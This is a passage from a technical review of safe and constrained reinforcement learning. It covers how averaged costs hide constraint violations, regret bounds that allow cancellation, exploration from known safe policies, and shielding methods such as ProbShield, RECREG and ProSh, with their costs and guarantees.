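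Averages over episodes can also hide severe violations. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 36.1 over 1,200 test episodes of a driving task. About 79 percent of the episodes were within the limit, but 13.2 percent had a cost more than four times the limit, so most of the violations were severe. CPO's result on CarGoal in the table above, 29.6 ± 108.5, is what a policy would produce if it had no cost in 93 percent of episodes and a cost of about 427 in each of the others.

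A single cost can also combine different kinds of harm. Ray and colleagues count touching a vase and hitting a gremlin equally, so a method could reduce one and increase the other without changing its score. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark based on industrial planning problems, reports violations of each constraint separately for CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS.

Learning curves usually also average over seeds, which can hide violations. If the limit is 25 and two runs both swing between costs of 5 and 45, one peaking when the other is at its lowest, their average is a flat line at 25. The plot shows no violation, although each run is over the limit half the time. Smoothing a single run over neighbouring iterations can also hide violations.

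An average over seeds can also hide a run that failed completely. SAC-Lagrangian's cost on HalfCheetah was 195.3 ± 389.3. One policy with a cost of about 975 in every episode and four with costs near zero would produce almost exactly those numbers. If that is what happened, four of the five policies met the limit, and the average is far from the cost of any of the five.

Such a failure may not appear at all in a study with only a few seeds. If one training run in ten goes badly wrong, the chance of seeing no failures is 81 percent with GUARD's two seeds, 73 percent with Safety Gym's three, 59 percent with five and 35 percent with ten. It would take 29 seeds to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds after finding that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that, but those intervals show only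 how precisely a study has measured the average run.

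## What must a learner know in advance to avoid violations?

No algorithm can guarantee training without violations unless it starts with some knowledge of what is safe, such as a policy that is already safe. With enough knowledge, several algorithms provably keep every iterate within the cost limit. But some work only with a finite set of states, and others need far more data per update than researchers normally collect.

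### Two buildings that look the same

Suppose a robot delivers parcels along a corridor and has never driven over a metal plate that would shorten its route. In one building the plate is solid, and using it would earn extra reward in every later episode. In another building the plate covers a shaft and gives way. The buildings are otherwise identical, so the robot can't tell from its data which one it is in until it drives onto the plate.

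Any learning algorithm therefore has the same probability *p* of ever trying the plate in one building as in the other. It wrecks the robot with probability *p* if the plate gives way, and it gives up the shortcut for good with probability 1 − *p* if the plate is solid. These probabilities add up to 1, so no algorithm can make both small.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* applies this reasoning to CMDPs with unknown costs and transitions, where a learner can't know that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) likewise states that safety can't be guaranteed without any assumptions about the constraints.

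One accident would be enough to learn from if the learner kept the data from it, but Ray and colleagues point out that many learners don't. Standard model-free methods, which learn without building a model of the environment, "must continually experience unsafe events" if they keep no store of past data. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian discard each batch after using it. Once the policy avoids hazards, new batches contain few hazard steps and so provide little information about what would happen if the policy moved back towards them.

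The weights retain some of what the network learned from earlier batches, so "must" is slightly too strong. But later updates aimed at increasing reward can overwrite this knowledge. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend research on methods that store data or learn a model, which could prevent many repeated accidents but not the first one.

### When violations cancel out

Since a learner without prior knowledge will make some mistakes, much of the theory concerns how quickly they add up. Reward regret is the total, over *K* episodes, of how much less each policy earns than the best feasible policy. The simplest counterpart for cost is the net violation:

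$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(J_C(\pi_k) - d\right)$$

In this sum, a safe episode can offset an unsafe one. If the expected costs of 100 iterates alternate between 0 and 50 and the limit is 25, the net violation is zero. The cost regret, which counts only the excess over the limit, is 50 × 25 = 1,250.

Reward regret can cancel in the same way. If each step in a hazard adds 0.1 to the reward, the unsafe policies earn 2.5 more than a policy exactly at the limit, and the safe ones earn 2.5 less. If the policy at the limit is the best feasible one, regret and constraint violation both sum to zero, even though half the policies spent twice the permitted time in hazards.

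*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* analysed four algorithms for CMDPs with finitely many states and actions. It bounded cost regret for the two that solve a linear program before each episode, but only net violation for the two that adjust a Lagrange multiplier. The paper left open whether Lagrangian methods could do better.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that Lagrangian methods can achieve regret bounds in which safe episodes don't offset violations in others. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, describes that algorithm as computationally inefficient. It offers a primal-dual method that uses an entropy bonus and needs less computation, but its bound is much weaker.

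| Method | How it enforces the limit | What the theorem bounds | Growth over *K* episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP, OptCMDP-bonus | Linear program | Cost regret | $\sqrt{K}$ |
| OptDual-CMDP, OptPrimalDual-CMDP | Lagrange multiplier | Net violation | $\sqrt{K}$ |
| Müller and colleagues | Augmented Lagrangian | Cost regret | $\sqrt{K}$ |
| *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* | Lagrange multiplier with entropy bonus | Cost regret | $K^{0.93}$ |

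If cost regret grows as $\sqrt{K}$, the average violation per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. If it grows as $K^{0.93}$, halving the average violation requires more than 10,000 times as many episodes.

The primal-dual method with the entropy bonus did better in practice than this rate suggests. On a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating and breaking the limit for as long as it ran, while the new method's oscillations died down. Changing the standard method's learning rate changed the speed of its oscillations but not their size. The researchers chose the new method's settings by experiment, because the settings in the theorem would have taken many more episodes to show a benefit.

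A bound on cost regret also limits how many iterates can exceed the cost limit by a given amount. If the regret is 1,250, at most 125 iterates can exceed the limit by 10 or more. A net violation of zero does not restrict this number.

Some recent work still allows cancellation. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) sums the signed differences before replacing a negative total with zero, so the alternating sequence above would still have no violation. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies problems whose transitions depend on a small number of features that the algorithm must learn. It warns that cost regret can grow linearly with the number of episodes even when net violation is zero, and that its guarantees do not imply safety in each episode.

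### Some policy must be strictly safe

Many of these theorems assume Slater's condition, also called strict feasibility, which requires at least one policy to have an expected cost strictly below the limit. The optimal Lagrange multiplier is at most the highest possible return divided by the gap between that policy's cost and the limit. If a robot can earn at most 30 per episode and some policy's cost is 20 below the limit, the multiplier never needs to exceed 1.5. If the safest policy is only 0.1 below the limit, the multiplier may have to reach 300, and the regret bounds get worse accordingly.

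Slater's condition fails whenever the limit is zero and costs can't be negative, as in the GUARD benchmark. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) proves a bound that doesn't depend on the Slater gap and grows as the square root of the number of episodes. The bound is on net violation, but this matters less at a limit of zero because no policy can be under the limit, so there are no negative terms to cancel the positive ones.

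To stay within the limit from the first episode, the learner has to know a strictly safe policy, whereas Slater's condition requires only that one exists.

### Exploring from a known safe policy

A learner that knows a safe policy can explore without violating the constraint if that policy's expected cost is below the limit. Suppose a Safety Gym robot has a baseline policy that averages 5 hazard steps per episode, and the limit is 25. An episode has 1,000 steps, so no policy can exceed 1,000 hazard steps. At the start of each episode, the robot can choose an untested policy with probability 0.02 and the baseline otherwise. Even if every step of the untested policy is a hazard step, the expected total is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 24.9 hazard steps per episode, which is within the limit.

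*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses this kind of mixture from the first episode. The algorithm can use the new policy more often as its upper estimate of that policy's cost falls. The paper proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode.

This doesn't contradict the argument about the two buildings. The robot still risks driving onto the plate, and the limit permits that risk because it applies to the average. If the limit is zero, or a single accident is unacceptable, the baseline leaves no margin for that risk.

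*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the baseline differently. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, counts how often it has taken each action in each state and adds to each estimated cost a margin that shrinks as the count grows. It then picks the most promising policy among those that would meet the limit even with these margins. With high probability, no episode's policy breaks the limit, and reward regret still grows as $\sqrt{K}$.

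At first the margins are so large that no policy qualifies, so OptPess-LP runs only the baseline, possibly for a very long time. For example, suppose a problem has ten states, five actions and ten steps per episode, with a cost limit of 2 and a baseline cost of 1. In a run of a billion episodes at 99 percent confidence, the formulas imply that OptPess-LP would run only the baseline for about the first 150 million.

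Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, also found that OptPess-LP chose the baseline for long stretches when they implemented it. Their algorithm, DOPE, adds margins to the costs too, but it encourages exploration by being more optimistic about where unfamiliar actions may lead. It has the same guarantee of zero violation as OptPess-LP and a smaller bound on reward regret, and it learned much faster in their simulations.

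Both algorithms assume that the baseline's expected cost is known, although Liu and colleagues show that theirs can work without this assumption. Estimating the expected cost can take many episodes if the learner knows only that each episode's cost lies between 0 and 1,000. If the baseline averages 5, a learner using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, needs about 5,800 episodes to establish with 99 percent confidence that the true average is below 25. That is more than half of a 10,000-episode training run, though a bound that also used the observed variance could require fewer.

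If the learner doesn't know a safe policy, the theorems have to permit some violations. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, needs to know only that some policy achieves a particular cost below the limit. They prove that its total net violation stays below a constant however long it runs. Costs below the limit offset costs above it in this total, so the theorem doesn't rule out costs that alternate between 0 and 50 forever.

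*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confines violations to an initial phase, in which the algorithm may run unsafe policies while it gathers estimates. It uses these estimates to obtain a starting policy and an upper bound on that policy's cost. With high probability, every later policy is safe, so the total violation is at most the number of episodes in the initial phase times the highest possible cost of an episode. For the Safety Gym robot, an initial phase of 100 episodes could involve up to 100,000 hazard steps.

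### Limiting the step size near the boundary

Counting visits to each state doesn't work for a robot with continuous sensors, because it may never receive the same reading twice. LB-SGD, a method from Usmanova and colleagues, instead assumes smoothness, a known limit on how quickly the slope of the cost can change as the policy's parameters change. Like IPO, it maximises reward plus a logarithmic barrier, but it also calculates how large each update can safely be.

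Let *m* be the policy's margin below the limit, *u* the slope of the cost in the direction of the step, and *M* the cap on how fast that slope can change. LB-SGD keeps the length of the step to at most

$$\frac{m}{2|u| + \sqrt{mM}}$$

This limit on step length guarantees that an update uses no more than half of the margin, so if the first policy is strictly feasible, every later one is too. With a margin of *m* = 10, *u* = 4 and *M* = 10, the step can be up to 0.56 long, and the cost can rise by at most 3.8. With a margin of 0.1 and the same *u* and *M*, the longest permitted step is 0.011.

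The algorithm has to estimate the margin and the slope from noisy data, so it uses cautious values from confidence intervals. These estimates have to be more accurate as the policy gets closer to the limit. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that, for a fixed accuracy, the number of episodes required per update grows as $1/m^4$, where $m$ is the margin. If 30 episodes were enough for an update at a margin of 10, an update at a margin of 1 would require 300,000, which is 30 times as many as in a whole training run with a simple Safety Gym robot.

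The theory also assumes that whenever the policy is close to a limit, some change to its parameters would reduce the cost at or above a minimum rate. This keeps the margin from becoming too small. Ni and Kamgarpour give an example where this assumption fails and the policy comes exponentially close to the limit, so learning requires an enormous amount of data.

LB-SGD provably keeps every iterate in a CMDP within the limit with high probability, without a simulator. Under further assumptions, the final policy is also close to optimal. The number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. For a comparable method that guarantees zero violation only on average, halving the error takes 16 times as much.

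In a small grid world, LB-SGD stayed within the limit and set its step sizes automatically. IPO and a primal-dual method also stayed within the limit, but only after Ni and Kamgarpour tuned the step sizes for both by hand. Automatic step sizes are useful on a real robot, where each tuning run could itself break the limit.

### Do the assumptions hold for neural networks?

The methods that count visits don't apply directly to a neural network that receives lidar readings. LB-SGD's theory covers continuous states and policies with many parameters, but the method still requires a feasible starting policy, known smoothness constants and very large batches.

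A feasible starting policy is the easiest of these to obtain. A designer could write a cautious controller or train a policy in a simulator, then measure its constraint cost on the real robot. Starting from random weights could cause the harm the method is meant to prevent.

Smoothness is harder to establish. Networks that use ReLU, a common activation function with a sharp corner, don't satisfy the assumption as stated. For networks with smooth activations, Usmanova and colleagues suggest estimating the constants. But the proof holds only if the estimates are true upper bounds, and if an estimate is too low, a step could take the policy over the limit.

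Policies that choose among a fixed set of actions cause another difficulty as they become nearly deterministic. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that common policies of this kind, including neural ones, then violate an assumption behind the convergence theorem, so the policy could stop improving. Their safety theorem doesn't use that assumption, but it does require that some change to the parameters reduce cost at the minimum rate. There may be no such change, because changing the parameters of a nearly deterministic policy barely alters its behaviour. Ni and Kamgarpour suggest restricting the parameters so that the policy always keeps some randomness.

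Batch size is the largest practical obstacle. With one cost limit, the formula for the number of episodes per update includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^{14}$, which is 10²⁸ at γ = 0.99. The formula also divides by a power of the minimum rate at which cost can fall near the limit. That rate may be higher when γ is close to 1, which can cancel part of the factor. Even then, the theorem gives no reason to think a batch of 30 episodes would be enough.

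Newer policy-gradient results require less of this prior knowledge but give weaker guarantees. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that a primal-dual method converges to a nearly optimal policy, and that setting a slightly stricter limit can remove the remaining violation. These guarantees apply only after convergence and don't cover the policies the method tries during training.

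Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether every method that keeps all its iterates safe needs the extra samples that LB-SGD uses, or whether a better algorithm or proof could reduce the number.

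## How does a shield close the gap, and what does it cost?

A shield checks each action against a model of what is dangerous and blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the agent takes them. With a correct model, it can keep an agent safe from the first step of training, which CPO and Lagrangian methods can't do. But someone has to supply that model, and the agent may earn less reward.

The robot with the metal plate could have avoided the shaft only with outside knowledge, such as a building plan. A shield applies that kind of knowledge to every action.

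### The classical shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Before training starts, their method builds the shield from a safety rule and an abstract model of the environment.

The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It can be as simple as "never enter the lava", or it can depend on what happened earlier. For example, a rule in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) for the Atari game Seaquest requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A 31-state automaton tracks this rule during play.

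The abstract model describes how the environment can change but omits whatever doesn't affect safety. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) omitted the coins from its model of a Pac-Man game because they affect only the reward. The positions and directions of Pac-Man and one ghost still gave more than 100,000 states.

An algorithm then finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever. It starts with the set of states that don't break the rule and removes any state where no action is certain to keep the agent in the set. Each removal can leave other states without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats this step until there are no more states to remove.

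Suppose a robot is driving straight towards lava. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves forward as many cells as its new speed. If its speed is 2 and the next cell is lava, even slowing to 1 takes it into the lava, so the algorithm removes this state in the first round. If its speed is 3 and the lava is three cells ahead, even slowing to 2 leads to the state removed in the first round, so the algorithm removes this one in the second. If the lava is four cells ahead instead, the robot can slow to 2, then 1, then 0 before reaching it.

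Now suppose the robot is four cells from the lava and moving at a speed of 2. The shield lets it keep that speed but doesn't let it accelerate to 3, although accelerating wouldn't take it into the lava on that step.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, call these pre-shields and post-shields. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, so the learning algorithm must be able to use such a list. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, such as braking. It works with any algorithm, but it can bias learning, because the result the agent sees may come from an action it didn't choose.

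### Allowing a small risk

The classical shield permits an action only if its worst possible outcome is safe. This is too strict for many real machines. If every movement has a tiny chance of going wrong, the shield may block them all.

A probabilistic shield permits an action if its risk is below a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer's tool calculates the risk of action *a* in state *s* as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

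Here $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability, over all policies, of eventually reaching an unsafe state from *s′*. If *s′* is already unsafe, $p_{\min}(s')$ is 1.

Suppose a robot is beside lava and has a 0.1 probability of slipping in if it drives along the edge. If it doesn't slip and can then move away safely, the risk is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and a shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks the action. If the edge instead leads to a ledge where even the safest route has a risk of 0.03, the risk rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.127.

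This calculation depends entirely on the model. Suppose engineers measured a slip probability of 0.04 on a dry floor, but the floor is now wet and the true probability is 0.2. The shield allows the action, and the robot falls in 200 times in 1,000 attempts instead of the predicted 40.

Even with a correct model, a threshold on single actions doesn't limit the total risk. The calculation assumes that the agent follows the safest policy after the action, but the agent may take another permitted risk on the next step. If it takes a risk of 0.001 on each of 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one accident is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 percent.

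Pranger and Könighofer tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on a grid with slippery tiles beside lava, where the agent slips with probability 0.1. With either threshold, the agent quickly learned to earn a high reward and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it learned to reach the goal fairly well but kept falling in throughout training. They didn't compare the shield with CPO or a Lagrangian method.

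If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield permits the least risky one. This is sensible, since the agent has to do something, but it means the risk can exceed the threshold in some states.

### Limiting the total risk

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve the problem of accumulating risk by giving the agent a risk allowance for the whole episode. Their method, which later work calls ProbShield, guarantees that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays below a chosen limit *p* during and after training. The method requires knowing the exact probabilities of all safety-relevant transitions.

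The method adds a number *q* to each state, which is the highest probability of future failure that the agent is still allowed. At the start, *q* = *p*. Whenever the agent acts, it also chooses a new allowance for each state it might reach. The shield enforces two conditions on these choices:

- The average of the new allowances, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, can't exceed the current allowance.
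- The new allowance for a state can't be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state. For an unsafe state, it must be 1.

These conditions imply the guarantee. The average allowance starts at *p* and never rises, and every episode that reaches an unsafe state has an allowance of 1 at that point. If more than a fraction *p* of episodes reached an unsafe state, the average would exceed *p*. The argument doesn't depend on what the policy has learned, so the guarantee holds for an untrained network as well as the final policy.

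Suppose *p* is 0.05 and the robot can save time by driving along an edge with a slip probability of 0.02. After crossing safely, it can have an allowance of up to 0.0306, because 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.0306 ≈ 0.05. If the slip probability is 0.1, the robot can take the edge with probability at most 0.5 and otherwise go around. A threshold of 0.05 on each action would block this edge and lose the extra reward.

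The second condition needs an upper bound on the smallest achievable risk. Value iteration, the usual way to calculate this risk, starts from zero and works upwards, so stopping early underestimates the risk. The agent could then enter a state with an allowance that no policy can keep to. ProbShield instead uses a version of value iteration that tightens both an upper and a lower bound on the risk.

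In tests on a media-streaming problem, four versions of two grid worlds, and Pac-Man, ProbShield kept the agent safe throughout training. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also seemed to learn the constraint, but they earned less reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that these two methods converge slowly when the safety requirement is very restrictive. The comparison favours ProbShield because it was given the probabilities that the other two methods had to learn by trial and error.

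Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, takes a simpler approach. It gives each step a risk threshold, and the thresholds add up to no more than the limit for the episode. The shield accepts an action only if a backup policy could take over afterwards with a risk below that step's threshold. By adding up the thresholds, they prove that the total risk stays within the limit.

Equal thresholds can be very restrictive. A limit of 0.05 over 1,000 steps leaves 0.00005 per step, which would always block the edge with a slip probability of 0.02. RECREG can instead keep a running budget. It subtracts the immediate risk of each action, then divides by the probability of surviving that action. In this example, that leaves (0.05 − 0.02)/0.98 ≈ 0.0306, the same as with ProbShield.

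They compared the two methods with exact models. The table shows the measured probability of a safe episode, with the return in parentheses.

| Task | Required probability | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 (−21.4) | 0.990 (−26.0) |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 (1.00) | 0.978 (0.93) |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 (26.3) | 0.985 (19.0) |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997 (0.995) | 0.993 (0.966) |

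Each method missed its requirement once, by an amount within the experimental error. RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks, although only ProbShield's restrictions are proven to leave the best safe policy available. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to ProbShield's more complicated actions. Its agent must choose an allowance for every possible next state, so it has much more to learn.

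### Shields that have to learn

All these guarantees assume the transition probabilities are known before training. Many researchers therefore use shields that learn some or all of their model. These shields are easier to use but have weaker guarantees.

A safety layer is the linear filter that made the ant less safe in the GUARD benchmark. It makes the smallest change to an action that brings a predicted safety measure within the limit. Suppose the measure is predicted to be 0.2 plus 0.5 times the robot's speed, and the limit is 0.5. If the policy chooses a speed of 1, the prediction is 0.7, so the layer reduces the speed to 0.6. But if the true slope is 0.8 rather than 0.5, the corrected action produces 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, which is still over the limit.

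Other filters use a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of failure after each action. A conservative safety critic is designed to overestimate this probability. If an ordinary critic would estimate the risk of driving along the edge at 0.04, a conservative one might estimate it at 0.08, and the filter would block the action. The filter might also block a useful action with a true risk of only 0.03. In states unlike any in the critic's training data, its estimates may still be too low.

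Which actions a shield blocks also depends on which policy the critic evaluates. In Recovery RL, an earlier method, the critic estimates the risk of the combined system, in which the task policy acts and a backup policy sometimes takes over. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this can block actions unnecessarily, because an unsafe task policy raises the estimated risk even in states where the backup policy could easily keep the agent safe. RECREG estimates only the backup policy's risk.

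#### ProSh

ProSh, a later method from some of the ProbShield researchers, uses a learned critic to limit expected cost, as in a CMDP. The agent has a cost budget, and the critic estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the policy's choices would exceed the budget on average, the shield replaces them with a backup action some of the time. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 2 and the critic estimates a cost of 4 for the proposed action and 1 for the backup. The shield chooses the backup with probability 2/3, because 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2.

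The proof permits the expected cost to exceed the starting budget by up to

$$\frac{2\gamma\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. At γ = 0.99, this is about 200Δ. An error of 0.1 therefore permits an excess of about 20, eight times the Safety Gym robot's discounted limit of 2.5. Keeping the excess to 0.25 would require an error of no more than about 0.0013, including for actions the robot has never tried. The bound is less sensitive to γ than CPO's, but it is still hard to use in practice.

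ProSh did much better in experiments than the bound suggests. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared it with CPO, FOCOPS and three other methods on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three seeds each. The cost limit was 10 on four tasks and 5 on the two in which a robot drives to goals.

ProSh stayed under the limit throughout training on two running tasks, and after a few steps on two tasks in which a robot circles inside a boundary. CPO broke the limit on all four tasks and in most cases earned similar or lower rewards than ProSh. ProSh's average cost was also under the limit on both goal tasks, though adding the standard deviation puts it over the limit on the one with the car. CPO and FOCOPS earned more reward on both goal tasks but kept breaking the limit.

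The only other consistently safe method in these tests was a version of PPO with the visible cost budget of Sootla and colleagues. It earned the most reward on one running task but almost none on the goal tasks. The results suggest a learned shield can be safer than CPO in practice, but three seeds provide little evidence about rare failures.

#### Learning the transition probabilities

RECREG can also estimate transition probabilities from the agent's experience. Small errors in these estimates can add up over multiple steps, so RECREG's theorem requires each transition distribution to be accurate to within 0.001 for the predicted risk over the next ten steps to be accurate to within 0.01.

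According to the theorem's proof, an agent in a grid with 81 states and four actions would have to try each action in each state about 130 million times to reach 99 percent confidence, including driving towards the lava from the cell beside it. Unless the data come from a simulator or another safe source, the agent has to take many of the actions that the shield is supposed to block before it can obtain this guarantee.

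A third version of RECREG learns the risks without estimating the transition probabilities. It converges to the correct shield with unlimited training but has no guarantee before then. Of the three versions, only the one given the exact model is safe from the start.

Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RECREG with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and several other methods on small problems, with ten seeds each. RECREG met the required probability of safety on almost every problem, while the safety of the other methods varied more. When the other methods met the requirement, they often got less reward. These figures cover the last 100 episodes of training, so they don't show how many accidents happened while the shield was still learning.

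#### Recovery with a backup controller

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* reduces the need for prior knowledge in another way. Its shield learns how the system moves, but it starts with a simple backup controller and a set of states from which that controller is known to keep the system safe indefinitely.

When the agent proposes an action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took it and the backup controller then took over. The shield makes these predictions with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty is usually larger where the model has little data. The shield allows the action only if the whole range of likely positions stays safe and ends inside the backup controller's safe set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts immediately.

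The table shows the return at the end of training for all ten tasks, averaged over five seeds, with the measured probability of safety in parentheses.

| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 200 (1.00) | 200 (1.00) | 188 (0.91) |
| Balance while moving | 31 (1.00) | 152 (0.98) | 171 (0.81) |
| Mountain car | 91 (1.00) | −30 (0.995) | 73 (0.88) |
| Obstacle 1 | 32.2 (1.00) | 32.5 (1.00) | 32.9 (1.00) |
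| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 (1.00) | 15.3 (0.94) | 34.2 (0.00) |
| Obstacle 3 | 4.7 (1.00) | 8.6 (0.90) | 33.4 (0.15) |
| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 (1.00) | 8.6 (0.92) | 33.4 (0.00) |
| Road | 23.0 (1.00) | 22.9 (0.97) | 22.9 (0.00) |
| Two-dimensional road | 23.9 (1.00) | 24.0 (0.97) | 24.1 (0.07) |
| Hopper | 1,000 (1.00) | 1,005 (0.98) | 624 (0.00) |

The shield was the only one of the three that ended with a perfect safety record on every task. On the road tasks, it lost almost no reward. But when the robot had to balance a pole while moving at a target speed, the shield earned only a fifth as much reward as CPO, which was safe with a probability of 0.98. Two other shields in the same test, both given the exact dynamics, earned rewards of 43 and 65. If a fallen pole only means restarting a simulation, CPO is the better choice for this task.

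On Hopper, a one-legged robot that is meant to hop forwards, the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright, but entirely through the backup controller's actions. The researchers had designed that controller from the simulator's dynamics, and it could keep the robot safe only in a small region around one posture. CPO earned about the same return and was safe with a probability of 0.976.

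Measured safety on Hopper was perfect, which is also better than the theorem guarantees. Each step had a permitted risk of 0.0001, which adds up to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, so the theorem guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.9. The theorem also assumes that the learned model is well calibrated, and it wasn't at the beginning of training.

### What the policy learns behind a shield

An agent that never experiences an accident may not learn to avoid one. Suppose the robot keeps choosing to drive into the lava, and a post-shield makes it brake each time. If the learning algorithm records the braking as the result of that choice, the choice looks harmless. The policy can then keep making it, and the robot will drive into the lava as soon as someone removes the shield.

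The Gaussian-process experiments show that this can happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* also tested each learned policy without its shield, and some were still unsafe at the end of training. They were unsafe even though training gave no reward after the first unsafe step of a simulated episode, which should have discouraged dangerous behaviour.

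RECREG assigns a value of zero to every action the shield rejects. Since rewards in its theory are never negative, a safe action is always at least as good as a rejected one, and the policy gradually stops proposing the rejected ones. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that a policy can otherwise get stuck on a high-reward action that the shield wrongly allowed early in training.

S-3PO, in which Sun and colleagues combine a safety monitor with SCPO, uses its imaginary cost for the same purpose. The policy can therefore become safer even while it relies on the monitor.

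A shield can also make learning easier. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The agent quickly learned the task with a shield designed for an opponent that always makes the worst possible move for the agent. Without a shield, it never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low. The shield blocked the moves that led to capture, so the agent only had to learn to reach the goal.

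### The cost of a correct model

Building the model can take more work than training the agent. Pranger and Könighofer write that shielding has seen little use in reinforcement learning partly because it requires expertise in formal modelling. Their tool can generate the model automatically for its own grid worlds, but for any other environment the user has to write the model in a specialised language, along with a function that converts each observation into a state of the model.

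That function can fail too. If a position sensor is off by one cell, a robot beside the lava may appear to be a cell further away, and the shield will run its check correctly but on the wrong state.

The size of the model is another obstacle. Pranger and Könighofer's tool has to list every state, so it works only for small state spaces. In continuous systems, the computation needed to calculate the safe set exactly grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At ten grid points per variable, the cart and pole's four variables require 10,000 grid points, Hopper's 11 require 100 billion, and a robot with a camera requires vastly more.

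Simulating the future at every step avoids this calculation but can be slow. To show with 99 percent confidence that a risk is below 0.0001, a shield would have to simulate about 46,000 possible futures before each action and find no accident in any of them. The Gaussian-process shield avoids these simulations by calculating the range of likely outcomes directly. Its checks still take up most of the training time if it runs at every step, and its predictions require a lot of computation above about 20 state variables.

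Engineers can sometimes keep the model small because it has to include only what affects safety. A warehouse robot's shield might need the robot's stopping distance and the positions of nearby people, but not the contents of the shelves. Building such a model is much more realistic than modeling the whole warehouse. A small model works less well for a walking robot, because almost every joint affects whether it falls.

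### Why constrained training is still useful

CPO and Lagrangian methods need only a cost that can be measured after each step, and they work with policies that take camera images or have thousands of parameters. They can also limit quantities such as average energy use, for which a shield makes little sense because no single action is unsafe.

Constrained policy search algorithms such as CPO are a reasonable choice when training takes place in a simulator, as Wagner and colleagues assume. Simulated collisions take up computing time but do no physical harm, so earlier iterates don't need a safety guarantee and only the final policy has to be safe. A shield could even be a disadvantage if it prevents the agent from exploring and learning from harmless mistakes.

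The argument is weaker when the agent has to learn on a real machine, where its early mistakes cause real accidents. Engineers often know enough to prevent the worst accidents without modelling the whole task. A speed limit near people or a controller that can always stop the robot prevents only some accidents, but it works from the first episode, when a constrained policy has barely begun to learn what is unsafe.

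## What can be promised once the policy is deployed?

After training, developers can freeze a policy and test it. The tests support a firmer promise than CPO or a Lagrangian method provides during training, but only for that policy under the tested conditions.

The cost estimate from training is a poor substitute for this test, especially if developers pick the policy with the lowest estimate. Suppose the last 20 policies of a run all have a true cost of 30 against a limit of 25, and each estimate has a standard error of 7.3, as in the earlier example with 30 episodes. The lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 16 on average, well below the limit, even though the chosen policy's true cost exceeds it by 5.

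Operators may also switch off the randomness that the policy trained with, so that the robot always takes the most probable action. In the earlier example, the robot chooses between a shortcut with a cost of 1 and a detour with a cost of 0. If the limit is 0.6, the best policy within it takes the shortcut 60 percent of the time. Without randomness, the robot takes the shortcut every time, and its cost of 1 exceeds the limit. Removing randomness can also make a robot safer if random movements were pushing it into hazards, so operators need to test the version they will use.

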